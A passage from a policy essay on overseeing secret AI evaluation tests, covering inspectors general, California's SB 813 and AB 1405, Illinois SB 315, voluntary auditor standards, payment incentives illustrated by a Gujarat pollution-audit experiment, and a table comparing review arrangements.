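American inspectors general have a legal right to their agencies' records, including classified tests that outsiders can't read, and they report to Congress twice a year. The NSA's inspector general could check whether the agency's director applied the same threshold to every company's models, and tell Congress the answer without publishing the threshold. This would require technical staff or borrowed experts, since a generalist might confirm that the paperwork was in order but miss a fault in the test harness.

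Inspectors general also depend on the government they inspect. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in his first week back in office in January 2025. Reporting directly to the legislature is harder for a president to stop, but legislators have less time and may care more about embarrassing an opponent than about the quality of a test.

Both need someone to tell them where to look. A tester's employees are often the first to learn that an answer key is wrong, but confidentiality agreements may deter them from telling anyone outside. The Ethical Tech Project (2026), a non-profit group, includes protection for people who report concerns among its ten principles for government reviews of AI models.

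### What the new state laws require

California's SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a bill-tracking page, reproduces the final text, which requires applicants to describe the benchmarks and methods they intend to use. They may take payment from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also create procedures for suspending an organisation, taking into account conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

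Each organisation must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report that summarises its standards and methods and discloses relevant changes in its funding. It may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

This is close to a rule on test secrecy. The law doesn't list preventing gaming as a ground for redaction, so a tester might have to argue that its scenarios are trade secrets. But the report needs only summaries, so the tester could leave the scenarios out. The law doesn't specify who may read the unredacted originals, and it gives assessed developers no appeal. The agency could fill some of these gaps when it writes the criteria.

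Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes his bill, SB 813, as a voluntary framework, and no developer has to submit to an audit. A court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit.

California's other new law regulates auditors. From 2029, they must register before carrying out certain AI audits in the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and auditors can't punish employees for specified kinds of whistleblowing. An early draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the official summary of the final law mentions a ban only during the audit. The summary doesn't mention hidden test material.

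An Illinois law, SB 315, requires developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) adds that the bill sets rules on access, record-keeping and publishing the audit results.

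However, the audit examines whether the developer complied with the law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor might confirm that a developer had commissioned an outside test, as its safety framework promised, without checking whether the test's answers were right. The law therefore holds developers to account more than it does secret testers.

### Voluntary standards

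The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 has a similar limitation. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These check the companies that build AI, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

Evaluators have begun to write standards for their own work. In early 2026 AVERI proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of AI companies. The lowest resembles most current outside testing, in which testers have limited access, and the highest would be strong enough to support an international treaty. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators that includes the research organisation METR, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency.

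Buyers could use levels of this kind to see how much access an evaluator had. A certificate based on a hundred runs through a company's own interface deserves less confidence than one based on full access to the agent. However, the standards are voluntary, and evaluators can still write bad questions even with excellent access.

### Who pays, and who is qualified?

*Benchmarking is Broken* cites credit rating agencies such as Moody's as a model of credible oversight. This is an unfortunate example because bond issuers generally pay for their own ratings. In 2017 Moody's agreed to pay almost $864 million to settle US government claims over its ratings of mortgage investments before the 2008 crisis. SB 813's ban on payment by results wouldn't remove this pressure, since clients may not rehire an auditor that gives them a failing result.

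A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, suggests a better remedy. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the experimenters instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they visited cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it doesn't show how much the change in payment mattered by itself. A certifier could adopt all of them by charging every developer the same fee, assigning reviewers at random and rechecking some of their work.

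Finding the reviewers may be harder than paying them. Few people understand both collusion and AI agents, and many of them work for developers or would like to. A rival's engineers have the skill and the motive to find faults in a test that a competitor has passed. They especially should not read live scenarios, but they could review retired ones.

More reviewers also mean more chances of a leak. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking something each year, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five reviewers and 18% with twenty. Sampling limits the damage, because a reviewer who has read 60 of 1,000 scenarios can expose only 6% of the bank. But twenty reviewers with different samples of 60 could together see the whole bank.

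### Comparing the arrangements

The comparison below assumes that the certifier publishes its criterion and scoring method. If it doesn't, developers lack fair notice under all of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Fair notice | Reproducibility | Finding errors | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies write, run and certify | Little effect | Little effect, since everyone relies on one test | Better against favouritism than honest mistakes | Good; no single insider controls the whole test |
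| Independent experts inspect in confidence | Can check that scenarios fit the published criterion | Can rerun the same test | Good for faults they recognise | Each reader adds some risk of a leak |
| A second tester writes its own scenarios | Disagreement may reveal a vague criterion | Best check on whether a verdict depends on particular scenarios | Finds faults that change results, but not their cause | Good, unless developers can choose the easier tester |
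| The tester releases retired items | Gives developers worked examples | Anyone can repeat the old test | Best for mistakes that most experts share, but often late | Needs a steady supply of new scenarios |
| The tester reports to a legislature or inspector general | Can expose an unpublished or shifting criterion | Little, without technical staff | Good for unequal treatment and ignored complaints | Little risk if reports leave out test content |
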